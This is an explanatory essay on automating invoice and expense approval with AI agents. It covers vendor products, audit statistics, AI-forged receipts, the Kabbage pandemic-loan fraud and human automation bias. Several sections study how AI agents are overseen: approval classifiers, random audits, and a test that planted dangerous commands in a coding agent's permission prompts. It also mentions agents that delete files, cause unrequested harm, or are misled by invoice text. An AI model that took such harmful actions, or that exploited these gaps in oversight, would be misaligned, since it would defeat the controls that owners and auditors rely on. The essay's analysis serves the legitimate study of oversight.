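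Suppose a clerk misses one bad invoice in ten, and a manager independently misses one in ten of those that reach her. Together they let through one bad invoice in a hundred. If a single agent does both checks from the same misread document, it will probably make the same mistake twice and let through close to one in ten.

An agent with all three permissions removes the safeguard. It could create a supplier from the details in a PDF, approve that supplier's invoice and pay it, and the log would show an authorised user at every step. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) argues that an agent with this kind of authority is more dangerous than one that makes up numbers. If the agent can also edit purchase orders, it can change an order to match any invoice.

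Giving each of the three duties to a different agent formally restores their separation, but if all three agents run on the same model and read the same invoice, a sentence that misleads one may mislead the others. The separation is more useful if a person handles at least one duty, or if one check is a fixed rule that the invoice's text can't influence.

Ordinary accounting software already has gaps in its approval checks. One of Sage Intacct's approval policies automatically approves a bill when the employee who submitted it is also the approver for that amount. According to older developer documentation from BILL, a payments company, an administrator can pay a bill whatever its approval status. A firm may trust the few people who have such powers, but a software agent working under an administrator's account would have them too.

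Microsoft gives its Payables Agent its own user identity, so anyone reading the log can tell its actions from a clerk's. When the agent creates a supplier record, the software blocks the supplier until a person unblocks it. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* explains that the block leaves time to phone the supplier's finance department, a check that auditors often require. But the employee supervising the agent may have permission to unblock the supplier straight away to get the current invoice through. To separate the two duties, the firm has to give that permission to someone else.

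Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, now lets outside AI agents read and change its customers' data using each user's existing permissions. If an employee has collected too many permissions over the years, the agent gets all of them. Oracle offers an assistant that starts a separation-of-duties analysis when an employee requests access to a new role. The invented firm could run the same kind of analysis on its agents' accounts.

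### Where the products stop

The most cautious of the current products is an agent that cannot approve, reject or change a bill. ApprovalMax, whose approval software works with accounting programs such as Xero and QuickBooks Online, introduced it in October 2026. The agent compares each bill with the supplier's earlier ones. According to The Paypers, it flags unusual amounts, billing frequency, account codes and currencies, and shows the evidence to the approver. At the invented firm, it might have alerted the clerk to the supplier's rising prices, although rises of under 3% may not be unusual enough to flag.

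ApprovalMax's chief financial officer, Dan Schonfeld, said that approvers usually have the power to reject a bill but lack the information to do it. He argued that whoever approves a wrong payment remains accountable, and that no software can change this. The company's customers had asked that the records never show AI as the approver. This keeps responsibility clear, but a person still has to approve every bill, including the thousands that are obviously in order.

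Microsoft's agent goes further and prepares a draft invoice, with the supplier and account codes filled in. The FAQ says that a person must approve new suppliers and the conversion of a draft into an invoice, and that the agent never posts invoices by itself. Microsoft's overview says that the review of a draft depends on the agent's settings and confidence, and that the company intends to make some review steps optional in time. A firm therefore can't assume that the reviews required now will still be required after the next update.

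Microsoft's overview still lists order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection among the features the agent doesn't support, but *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*, from the user group Dynamics Communities, reports that version 27.3 added three-way matching. The agent is also limited to 500 invoices and 100 e-mails a day, so the invented firm's 400 daily invoices would fit only if somebody forwarded several in each e-mail.

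Oracle's agent stops for exceptions and passes the other invoices to the next step. Whether a person approves those invoices depends on the customer's own approval rules. Oracle was still releasing the agent selectively, and customers had to request it. In April 2026, Oracle (2026) announced a wider set of finance applications that can make decisions and carry them out.

SAP's *Invoicing Assistant* makes a similarly broad claim, describing a product that "fully automates" accounts payable, including payment scheduling and fraud detection, with minimal human input. SAP's *From automation to intelligence* makes a narrower claim. In its example of matching customers' payments to invoices, the software prepares a proposal, a person validates it, and the company's policies determine what can go through automatically. A buyer would need to see those policies to know how much human input counts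 as minimal.

Coupa's Payment Batch Creation Agent groups payments at the other end of the process. Coupa (2026) claims that in its first five weeks the agent ran 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. That is an average of 171 payments per batch and about $8,400 per payment. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a person or a separate system still had to approve the release before any money moved. If a separate system approves it, the whole batch can go out without anyone looking at it.

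Ramp's Policy Agent can approve employees' expenses without a human if they clearly follow the company's policy. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* explains that a company can limit these approvals to expenses below a certain amount, say $1,000, or to those from particular merchants or departments. If the policy is ambiguous, the agent is supposed to ask for a review. Reviewers can overrule the agent and ask the employee to repay the money.

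The agent works from its own version of the company's policy. According to Ramp's *Set Up Policy Agent*, the software shortens the original document, removes text that doesn't help with enforcement, and can add rules from the company's travel settings. Administrators can edit this version and add notes that employees can't see. Employees aren't told about the changes, so someone who follows the staff handbook may still have an expense rejected.

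| Product | What it does by itself | Where a person comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ApprovalMax's Approval Agent | Flags unusual bills | Every approval |
| Microsoft's Payables Agent | Drafts invoices | New suppliers and finished drafts |
| Oracle's Payables Agent | Reads and checks invoices, moves clean ones towards payment | Anomalies, and approvals the customer requires |
| SAP's Invoicing Assistant | Processes invoices and schedules payments | Where the customer's policies require it |
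| Coupa's Payment Batch Creation Agent | Groups payments | Release, unless a separate system does it |
| Ramp's Policy Agent | Approves expenses that meet the policy and conditions | Unclear cases and apparent violations |

Airwallex, another payments company, offers an agent that approves card expenses and reimbursements but not supplier bills. Expenses are a good place to start because they tend to be small, and a company can usually get its money back more easily from an employee than from a supplier. A false approval therefore costs less, so under Horvitz's rule the software can act at a lower confidence.

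Airwallex's *Admin guide* also says that the agent "can never be the sole decision-maker". Every approval rule must name a person, who receives any expense that the agent flags or can't process. But an expense that passes the agent's checks goes through without waiting for human review, so the agent may well be its only decision-maker. The guide does describe a useful safeguard. If a person rejects an expense that the agent had approved, the agent can't approve it when the employee resubmits it.

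### What the vendors' figures measure

Airwallex claims that its agent agrees with human reviewers 99.4% of the time. The company gives no sample size and doesn't say whether the reviewers had already seen the agent's answer. It also doesn't give the share of expenses that reviewers approve, and the 99.4% is not very informative unless it exceeds that share. The figure also counts an expense as correct if the agent and the reviewer made the same mistake.

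Ramp claims that its customers' reviewers need to check only 10–15% of transactions. For 100,000 invoices, that would leave at least 85,000 that no clerk opens. But this share measures saved work, and a program with no checks at all would score best on it. Coupa's announcement gives the number and value of the payments, but not how many the agent should have left out. CFOtech attributes the batches to a single customer, which would make them even weaker evidence about other firms.

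All these figures come from companies selling the software. ISG Research, an analyst firm, is a more independent source on adoption and found fairly low use of such agents in late 2025, but adoption figures don't measure how often the agents are wrong.

A firm can measure how often its software wrongly approves invoices by having clerks check a random sample of those nobody opened, which must include invoices that look normal. Suppose the software approves 85,000 invoices a year, and clerks check 2,000 of them and find six that it should have stopped. The error rate is 0.3%, or about 255 false approvals a year. With only six errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 550. At £4 an invoice, the check costs £8,000.

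## Where automatic approval fails

The invented firm can use random checks to estimate how many bad invoices its software approves, but not to find out why it approves them. Some causes lie in the software, some in the records it learns from, and some in who pays for a mistake, so they need different remedies.

### Bad invoices are rare

Suppose that 100 of the firm's 100,000 invoices are bad. The software catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly holds only 2% of the good ones. Over a year, that gives these results:

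| | Good invoices | Bad invoices | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held | 1,998 | 90 | 2,088 |
| Approved | 97,902 | 10 | 97,912 |
| Total | 99,900 | 100 | 100,000 |

Only 4.3% of the held invoices are bad, so clerks see about 22 good invoices for every bad one. If b is the share of all invoices that are bad, c the share of bad ones the software catches and f the share of good ones it holds by mistake, then

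share of held invoices that are bad = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

When only one invoice in 1,000 is bad, software that catches most bad invoices and wrongly holds only a small share of good ones can still hold more good invoices than bad ones. A vendor who tested the same software on equal numbers of good and bad invoices could truthfully report that 98% of the invoices the software held were bad.

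The holds are worth the money even though few of the held invoices are bad. At £4 each, the reviews cost about £8,400 a year, while the 90 bad invoices would have cost £90,000 at £1,000 each. But a clerk who has found nothing wrong with the last 22 invoices may not check the next one carefully.

Catching more bad invoices would barely raise the share of held invoices that are bad. If the software caught 99% of bad invoices, that share would rise only to 4.7%. If it instead wrongly held 0.2% of good invoices rather than 2%, the share would rise to 31%.

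A second check can do this if it uses different evidence from the first. For example, the software might search the buyer's e-mail for an agreed delivery charge before it passes a held invoice to a clerk. Suppose this search clears 90% of the good held invoices and wrongly clears 5% of the bad ones. The clerks then get about 285 invoices a year, 30% of them bad. The firm saves £7,200 a year on reviews and loses about £4,500 on the four or five extra bad invoices it pays.

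### Careless approvals become training data

Software trained on clerks' past decisions learns to repeat those decisions, including the mistakes. Suppose that last year clerks stopped 40 of 100 bad invoices and approved the other 60. A model that copied them perfectly would also stop only 40, but it would score 100% in a test against their decisions, while a model that stopped all 100 would be marked wrong on 60. A firm that compared two products this way could easily buy the worse one.

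The labels get less reliable once clerks see the software's recommendation before deciding. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this with 410 people, some of whom saw a language model's suggestions while labelling texts. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's, but didn't make them faster. On some categories, models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) were up to 0.56 higher when calculated against these labels than against labels from people who had worked alone.

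The texts in that experiment required subjective judgement. A suggestion can more easily sway someone judging whether a delivery charge is "reasonable" than someone checking whether two invoices are duplicates.

The remedy is a smaller set of better labels. The firm could have two clerks judge a few thousand past invoices and phone the supplier when the papers aren't enough to decide. The clerks shouldn't see the software's recommendation or whether the firm paid the invoice. Even if this set is too small to train on, it can test a model trained on the ordinary records. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a similar rule for people checking an AI model's labels on job advertisements. They shouldn't see the pay when they decide whether a job is remote, because they may be more inclined to call well-paid jobs remote.

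### Nobody examines what the software approves

Clerks open only the invoices that the software holds, so they learn of wrongly approved ones only through complaints. In the example above, a year's feedback would contain up to 1,998 corrections for invoices that were held unnecessarily and perhaps two or three for invoices that should have been held. Software that retrains on this feedback will learn to hold fewer invoices.

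Statisticians call the underlying problem selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for trial, yet courts want software to predict that. In an accounts department, approval is the decision that hides the outcome.

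A model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the other cases, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the extrapolation may be wrong. The usual statistical corrections require every case to have had some chance of being observed. If clerks never open invoices that scored above 0.996, most of the firm's invoices have no such chance.

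Auditing a random sample of automatically approved invoices restores the chance to catch wrong approvals. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proposes a similar check for companies that use automatic tests to decide which changes to an AI product to release. They would run a full trial on a random fraction of the changes that pass the tests, because they can't learn from unexamined releases whether the tests are reliable.

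The effect of a different policy is easier to estimate for automatic approvals than for bail decisions. A judge may act on something she noticed in court that no file records, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that such hidden information makes the estimate much harder. Software that approves by score uses only recorded information, so a fair sample of its approvals represents the rest.

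The sample doesn't have to be uniform. Clerks may prefer to check more of the doubtful approvals, but the firm must then correct for it. Suppose a worse program approves 98,000 invoices:

| Approved invoices | Number | Checked | Bad ones found | Each check stands for | Estimated bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High score | 90,000 | 900 | 1 | 100 invoices | 100 |
| Just above the threshold | 8,000 | 800 | 8 | 10 invoices | 80 |

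Weighting each of the nine errors found in 1,700 checks by the number of invoices it represents gives an estimate of 180 false approvals. Without weighting, the error rate is 0.53%, which implies about 520. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that the unweighted estimate can stay wrong no matter how many audits the firm pays for.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn audits into a way of setting the action threshold. Everything that scores below the threshold goes to a human auditor, along with a small random share of what scores above it. Each time the auditor finds an error, the threshold moves by

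η × (1 − π − α) / π

where π is the probability that this case would be audited, α is the share of errors the firm is willing to let escape and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose α is 10% and the firm spot-checks 2% of confident approvals. When a clerk finds an error among the held invoices, π is 1 and the threshold falls by 0.1η. When she finds one in a spot-check, π is 0.02 and the threshold rises by 44η. One missed error therefore counts for as much as 440 caught ones, and the software becomes more cautious very quickly.

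Gibbs and his colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape ends up within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of the target, where γ is the spot-check rate and n is the number of errors the AI system makes. The result holds however poor the scores are. For the invented firm, though, the guarantee is very weak. With 100 bad invoices a year and 2% spot-checks, the 1/γ term alone adds 0.5 to the margin, so as many as 60% of the bad invoices could escape and the guarantee would still hold.

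The paper acknowledges that the guarantee weakens when errors are rare, and offers an alternative target based on the share of all decisions that are unaudited errors. The firm could meet a target of 0.1% on that measure by approving everything. The paper's two safety tests used language models' responses to harmful requests. Errors made up 21% and 30% of cases, and the method came close to its targets. The method also assumes that the auditor is always right.

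Plain random audits are also less useful when errors are rare. If ten of 97,912 approved invoices are bad, a random check of 2,000 has about an 81% chance of missing them all. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, clerks would have to open about a quarter of the approved invoices, which would cost £100,000, while the ten errors cost £10,000. A check of 2,000 is still worth paying for because it would expose a serious fault. If the software let 500 bad invoices through, the clerks would find about ten.

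### When circumstances change

A model trained on past data can become inaccurate even if nobody changes it. Engineers call this drift, and it can cause errors of either kind.

Suppose a shortage of cardboard adds 6% to every packaging supplier's prices. The example firm gets 8,000 packaging invoices a year, or 32 a day, and its orders still show the old prices. All 32 now exceed the 3% tolerance, so the clerks have to check 40 invoices a day instead of 8. If the buyers have accepted the increase, the extra holds are all false alarms. The manager may well raise the tolerance to 10% to clear the backlog, then forget to lower it when prices settle.

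Software can also approve invoices for a contract that has been cancelled. A firm ends its £900-a-month cleaning service in March, for example, but the cleaners' billing system keeps sending invoices. The supplier, amount and date all match 60 earlier approvals, so the software approves the April invoice with high confidence. A clerk who remembered the cancellation might have caught the mistake. ApprovalMax's finance chief told The Paypers that people rely on memory when they are short of time, and that this works less well each time someone leaves the team.

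After a takeover, a supplier may have a new name, new prices and a new bank account. If the software treats it as a new supplier, it will hold good invoices for a while, but if it matches it to the old one, it will rely on a good record built under previous managers, even though the new managers may set prices differently.

The firm can detect some of these failures without checking any invoices. A jump in the average amount invoiced above the order, or in the share of invoices held, shows that the invoices have changed. The cleaning bill causes no such jump because it looks the same as before, even though it is no longer correct. A random audit might find it, but giving learned approvals an end date is more reliable. The cleaners' 60 precedents would then lapse when the contract ends, or after a year without anyone looking at one of their bills.

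A change to a supplier's bank account needs a fixed rule because it puts the whole payment at risk, not only an excess of £120. Whatever its confidence, the software should hold the payment until an employee has phoned the supplier to confirm the change. The employee should use a number the firm already had, because the one on the new invoice may belong to a fraudster.

### Forged documents that look familiar

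The learning methods described earlier all treat resemblance to past invoices as evidence that a new one is valid. This works fairly well against honest mistakes, but a forger can imitate a normal invoice, and the closer the imitation, the higher the score. In Maes and Kozierok's formula, a perfect imitation of an approved invoice has a distance of zero from the original and gets the maximum confidence.

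The most recent figures on how common AI forgery is come from expense receipts. AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. That September the share was about 14%, according to AppZen figures cited in *Expenses fraud* (2025) by ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), which took the number from Accounting Today. The 70.8% figure is based on 1,471 receipts, on which 745 employees at 174 companies claimed a total of $148,143.

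These are shares of the fakes AppZen caught, so they don't measure how much expense fraud there is, and some of the rise may come from better detection. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's chief technology officer says that fakes of all kinds are still an extremely small percentage of receipts. The sums are also small, about $850 per company. He thinks employees deliberately keep the amounts low enough for automatic approval. AI-made fakes do average about $100, compared with $182 for older ones made from templates, but this doesn't prove intent.

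Surveys suggest far more fraud. Emburse, which also sells expense software, reports in *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) that 34% of the American and British professionals it surveyed admitted to making a fake receipt with AI. The figure was 40% for the United States alone, and PYMNTS's breakdown suggests that this includes 6% who recreated a lost receipt, possibly for a real purchase. Either percentage is hard to reconcile with 745 employees at 174 large customers, unless detectors miss nearly all fake receipts or the survey greatly overstates the problem.

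Examining a document more closely may not reveal that it was altered. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents change the name, address and account numbers on 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms belonging to one of the researchers. Three experienced loan reviewers, who didn't know about the changes, made 132 judgements on the forged files, and only 14 (10.6%) included a concern that traced back to an actual edit.

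All 14 concerned mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Editing had introduced these mismatches, and the researchers had left them in. Reviewers reported 39% of the cases with a mismatch within one file and 6% of those with a mismatch only between files. They caught none of the 31 cases without a mismatch. They also complained about odd backgrounds on some savings statements, but the genuine statements had the same backgrounds.

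The study had only three reviewers, who earned at most $30 each, and no genuine files for comparison. The researchers work with a company that sells forgery detection. Still, the pattern suggests a task suited to software, since a program can quickly compare every account number across 45 files. This check would miss a forgery whose numbers all agreed.

For those cases the firm needs a record the forger doesn't control. PYMNTS recommends matching each receipt to the card transaction, which shows whether the employee spent the money, though not whether the dinner was for business. The firm can match an invoice to the warehouse's delivery record, provided the sender can't write to that record.

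### One mistake, thousands of invoices

A clerk who misunderstands a rule applies it wrongly to her own invoices until a colleague notices. Software applies the same misunderstanding to everybody's.

Suppose an update makes the invented firm's software read the quantity ordered where it should read the quantity delivered. Every short delivery now passes the three-way match. If 1% of the day's 400 invoices are for short deliveries, and each overcharges the firm by £200, the firm loses £800 a day. After six weeks, the software has wrongly approved 120 invoices, all of which look normal, and the firm has lost £24,000.

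An error rate averaged over the year hides this risk, because the losses arrive together. The firm can limit them by first running an update at the prepare depth, while the old version still makes the decisions, and comparing the results. It can also cap the total that the software may approve in a day, so that a person steps in when there are unusually many approvals.

Repetition does make the mistake easier to repair. Once someone finds the fault, the firm can run the corrected check over every past approval, which it could never do with a tired clerk's decisions. Bluevine, an American online lender, did something similar in 2020 when it tested its newly added fraud checks on old applications. The checks would have stopped 78% of the fraudulent applications it had already approved.

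### Kabbage and the pandemic loans

Bluevine was lending under the Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created in March 2020 to keep small businesses going during the pandemic. Private lenders approved the loans, the government's Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed them, and borrowers who spent the money on wages and other permitted costs didn't have to repay it. The program paid out nearly $800 billion by May 2021. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Samuel Kruger of the University of Texas and his colleagues found signs of fraud in 1.4 million loans worth $64 billion.

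Kabbage, an Atlanta company with an automated lending platform, handled more than 310,000 of the loans. A 2022 staff report by the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis used Kabbage's internal messages to reconstruct what went wrong. By July 2020, executives knew that the system had approved, without any manual input, applications with falsified tax documents. One group of fraudsters had submitted forged forms for identical loan amounts. The forms passed every automated check, but the banks that received the money noticed the fraud.

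Much of the evidence of fraud was already in the applications. Kabbage lent $17,931 to an orange grove in Minnesota and $20,833 to a nut farm whose address was a holiday cottage on the New Jersey coast. Both had filed the wrong tax form for a farm, reported no wages and stated profit margins above 80%, when American farms average about 14%. A commercial database couldn't verify the name, address or phone number of a supposed strawberry farm, yet the application's status was "Verified".

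Kabbage also had fewer people to notice such things. It cut the teams mainly responsible for fraud reviews from 84 employees in April to 42 in June, while it lent about $1.6 billion in May and $1.5 billion in June. It hired temporary contractors to do some of the work. One of the remaining analysts wrote that the level of fraud was "wildly underestimated". Another asked whether analysts should do nothing about odd-looking documents that the screening software had cleared.

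Reviewers received conflicting instructions. In early June a senior manager told them to decline an application if they were only 90% confident in approving it. Six weeks later another told them they needed a convincing reason to decline. The second instruction in effect lowered the action threshold, although nobody seems to have calculated one.

The payment terms help explain why the approval threshold fell. The SBA paid lenders for loans they made and nothing for applications they rejected. According to the Justice Department's *United States Joins Lawsuit Against Former Executives of Kabbage Inc*, Kabbage approved more than $7 billion in loans in 2020 and received over $217 million in fees, or about 3.1% of the amount lent. A lender that earns 3.1% on each loan and loses the whole loan if it is bad should approve only when it is at least 97% sure the loan is good. But a Kabbage risk manager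 told his team in July 2020 that "the risk here is not ours", and if somebody else bears the whole loss, Horvitz's rule gives a threshold of zero.

He was overstating it, because the guarantee held only if lenders met the program's requirements, including verifying borrowers' identities. The Justice Department's *Kabbage Inc. Agrees to Resolve Allegations* describes the 2024 settlement, which gave the government a claim of up to $120 million against the company. By then Kabbage had sold most of its business to American Express for about $850 million and what remained had gone bankrupt, so the government will recover only what the remaining assets allow.

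In the settlement, Kabbage admitted that it had counted some employee taxes twice, failed to exclude pay above $100,000 a year and miscalculated leave and severance. The Justice Department says that such errors inflated tens of thousands of loans, and alleges that Kabbage knew of them as early as April 2020 and kept approving miscalculated loans. It also alleges that Kabbage removed checks it had used before the pandemic and set its fraud thresholds too low. No court has ruled on these allegations, or on those in the suit against three former executives.

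In partial defence of Kabbage, consultants who found missing documents and failed identity checks in June 2020 still concluded that the company complied with the SBA's rules overall, and its head of policy blamed those rules for the fraud. ProPublica's *An Online Lender Gave Hundreds of PPP Loans to Fake Farms* notes that automated lenders reached small businesses that traditional banks weren't serving. Reviewing every application carefully would have made some of those businesses wait for money they needed to survive.

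Bluevine's record suggests that Kabbage could have done better without giving up automation. Bluevine did badly at first, and one fraudster told an accomplice that its process was "all automated". But its partner, Celtic Bank, was subject to federal anti-fraud rules, counted fraud cases by lender and met Bluevine's staff several times a week. Under pressure from the bank, Bluevine added software and manual reviews, and fraud fell steeply. Other things also changed over those months, so the new checks may not explain the whole drop.

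The invented firm could recreate Kabbage's incentives on a small scale. A software vendor that charges for each invoice handled without a clerk would gain from a low threshold for automatic approval without bearing the losses from false approvals. So would a finance manager whose bonus depends on the share of invoices approved automatically.

### What better models would change

A more capable model should help most where the evidence of a mistake is already in documents the software can read. It could cut false holds by finding the e-mail in which the buyer agreed to pay £120 for delivery, and it could find the letter that ended the cleaning contract. It would probably have flagged an orange grove in Minnesota. A model that applies a written policy also depends less on careless clerks' past approvals, although the firm still needs reliable labels to test it.

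Better models are less certain to help with forged documents, because forgers can use them too. When every number in a file agrees, the software has to check the file against the bank's or supplier's records, and its success depends more on which records it can access than on how well it reasons.

Better models don't supply the missing labels, and they make the remaining errors harder to measure. If a new model cut the invented firm's false approvals from ten a year to one, clerks would have to open 95% of the approved invoices to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. The new model would also repeat any systematic error as consistently as the old one did, and if many firms bought it, they would all make the same mistake at the same time.

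Accuracy also doesn't change who pays for the losses. A lender that collected a fee on every loan and expected the government to cover the losses could still have approved almost every application, even if a perfectly calibrated fraud score had let it estimate more precisely how many of its loans were fraudulent.

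## Why people approve what they should stop

The invented firm's software holds 2,088 invoices in a year, of which 90 are bad. Holding the bad ones helps only if the clerk who opens them sees what is wrong. If she approves half of the bad ones, the firm loses £45,000 and still pays for all the reviews.

Researchers who studied pilots and plant operators found several distinct reasons why people miss actions they should stop. The distinctions matter because a change that reduces one kind of miss can increase another.

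### Vigilance, complacency, bias and fatigue

People can't keep watching for something that hardly ever happens, which researchers call the vigilance problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. The invented firm's manager has a similar task when she reads the weekly payment batch of about 2,000 lines. If the software makes ten false approvals a year, one appears about every five weeks. Bainbridge adds that making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

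Complacency arises when software has worked well for a long time and its user stops checking it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that this happens when other tasks compete for the person's attention. For example, a clerk reconciling a bank statement gives little thought to the invoices the software is approving. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

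Automation bias can lead the clerk to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software didn't mention it. Parasuraman and Manzey treat it as overlapping with complacency because both depend on attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate the two by the type of software error. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while a failure to notice missing advice reflects complacency. At the invented firm, automation bias would therefore affect invoices that reach the clerk with a recommendation to approve, while complacency would affect those the software approves without telling her.

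Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, and it can occur even when the software recommends nothing. Someone who has already answered 60 prompts that morning asking whether a program may run a command may approve the next one without reading it.

More accurate software leaves people fewer mistakes to catch, but it can also make them worse at catching those that remain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, and catches 20 of the mistakes. After an upgrade, only 10 are wrong, but she catches just one. The firm is better off because 9 mistakes get through instead of 20, but her review now adds almost nothing.

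Bainbridge also points out a contradiction in asking an operator to check a machine that the company installed because it expected the machine to do better than the operator. When the computer uses more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

### How readily people follow AI advice

A clerk who approves a bad invoice after the software recommended it might have approved it anyway, so researchers need to know what she thought before she saw the recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which deals with pathologists, describes a measure of how often people start with the right answer and change it after seeing wrong advice.

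The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens also make it harder to object than to approve. If the invented firm's clerk can approve an invoice with one click but has to choose a reason and write to the supplier to hold it, the screen encourages her to approve.

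Other evidence suggests that such experiments may exaggerate the problem for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. The studies are few, but they are a reason for caution in applying results from paid testers to accountants.

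Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers think military education and teaching about AI may explain this, but they can't prove it because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point.

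Parasuraman and Manzey, however, conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it. A firm that trains its clerks should still assume they will follow some bad advice.

Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An accounts clerk who distrusts her software causes false holds, which do far less harm but still keep suppliers waiting.

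### A dangerous command among harmless ones

The largest recent test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which was replacing them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that a classifier would by default approve or block the actions of its coding agent. Until then, new users had approved actions by hand.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

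The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped the command, which is enough to complete this table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

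If auto mode and the testers both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and about 15% of those it blocked. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a person who reviews as these testers did adds little to an automated check.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue probably explains much of this fall, but it can't easily explain why testers approved most of the dangerous commands early on. They may not have read or understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to files in a test environment.

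The study's main weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer who sees a command that would delete her own work has more reason to stop it. But she may also have approved thousands of prompts in the same program and read them even less carefully than the testers did. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

The comparison also doesn't count harmless commands blocked by mistake, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. The company sells the product and was explaining why it had changed the default. The programmer Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous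 commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison is limited because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. People may choose manual approval because their work is riskier.

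The experiment compares auto mode with how people usually review commands, which may be much worse than careful review. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic said that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care, and advised against replacing careful human review with it for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Approving commands and approving plans

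Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Like the doctors' override rates, this figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. But together with the result for planted commands, it suggests that many people approve without reading.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user usually has an opinion about it. Plans also appear much less often than permission prompts. The high rejection rate suggests that people do read them.

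The fact that people reject some plans doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different approach, so many of the rejected plans were probably harmless. A plan can also leave out the step that causes the damage. At the invented firm, "resolve the price differences on this month's invoices" sounds sensible, and only a later step shows that the agent will change the purchase order from £4,700 to £4,820.

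Individual approval prompts show the step but often not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For instance, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

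People who find permission prompts uninformative look for ways to avoid them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely practitioners checked agents depended on trust, time pressure, and the task's importance and consequences. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

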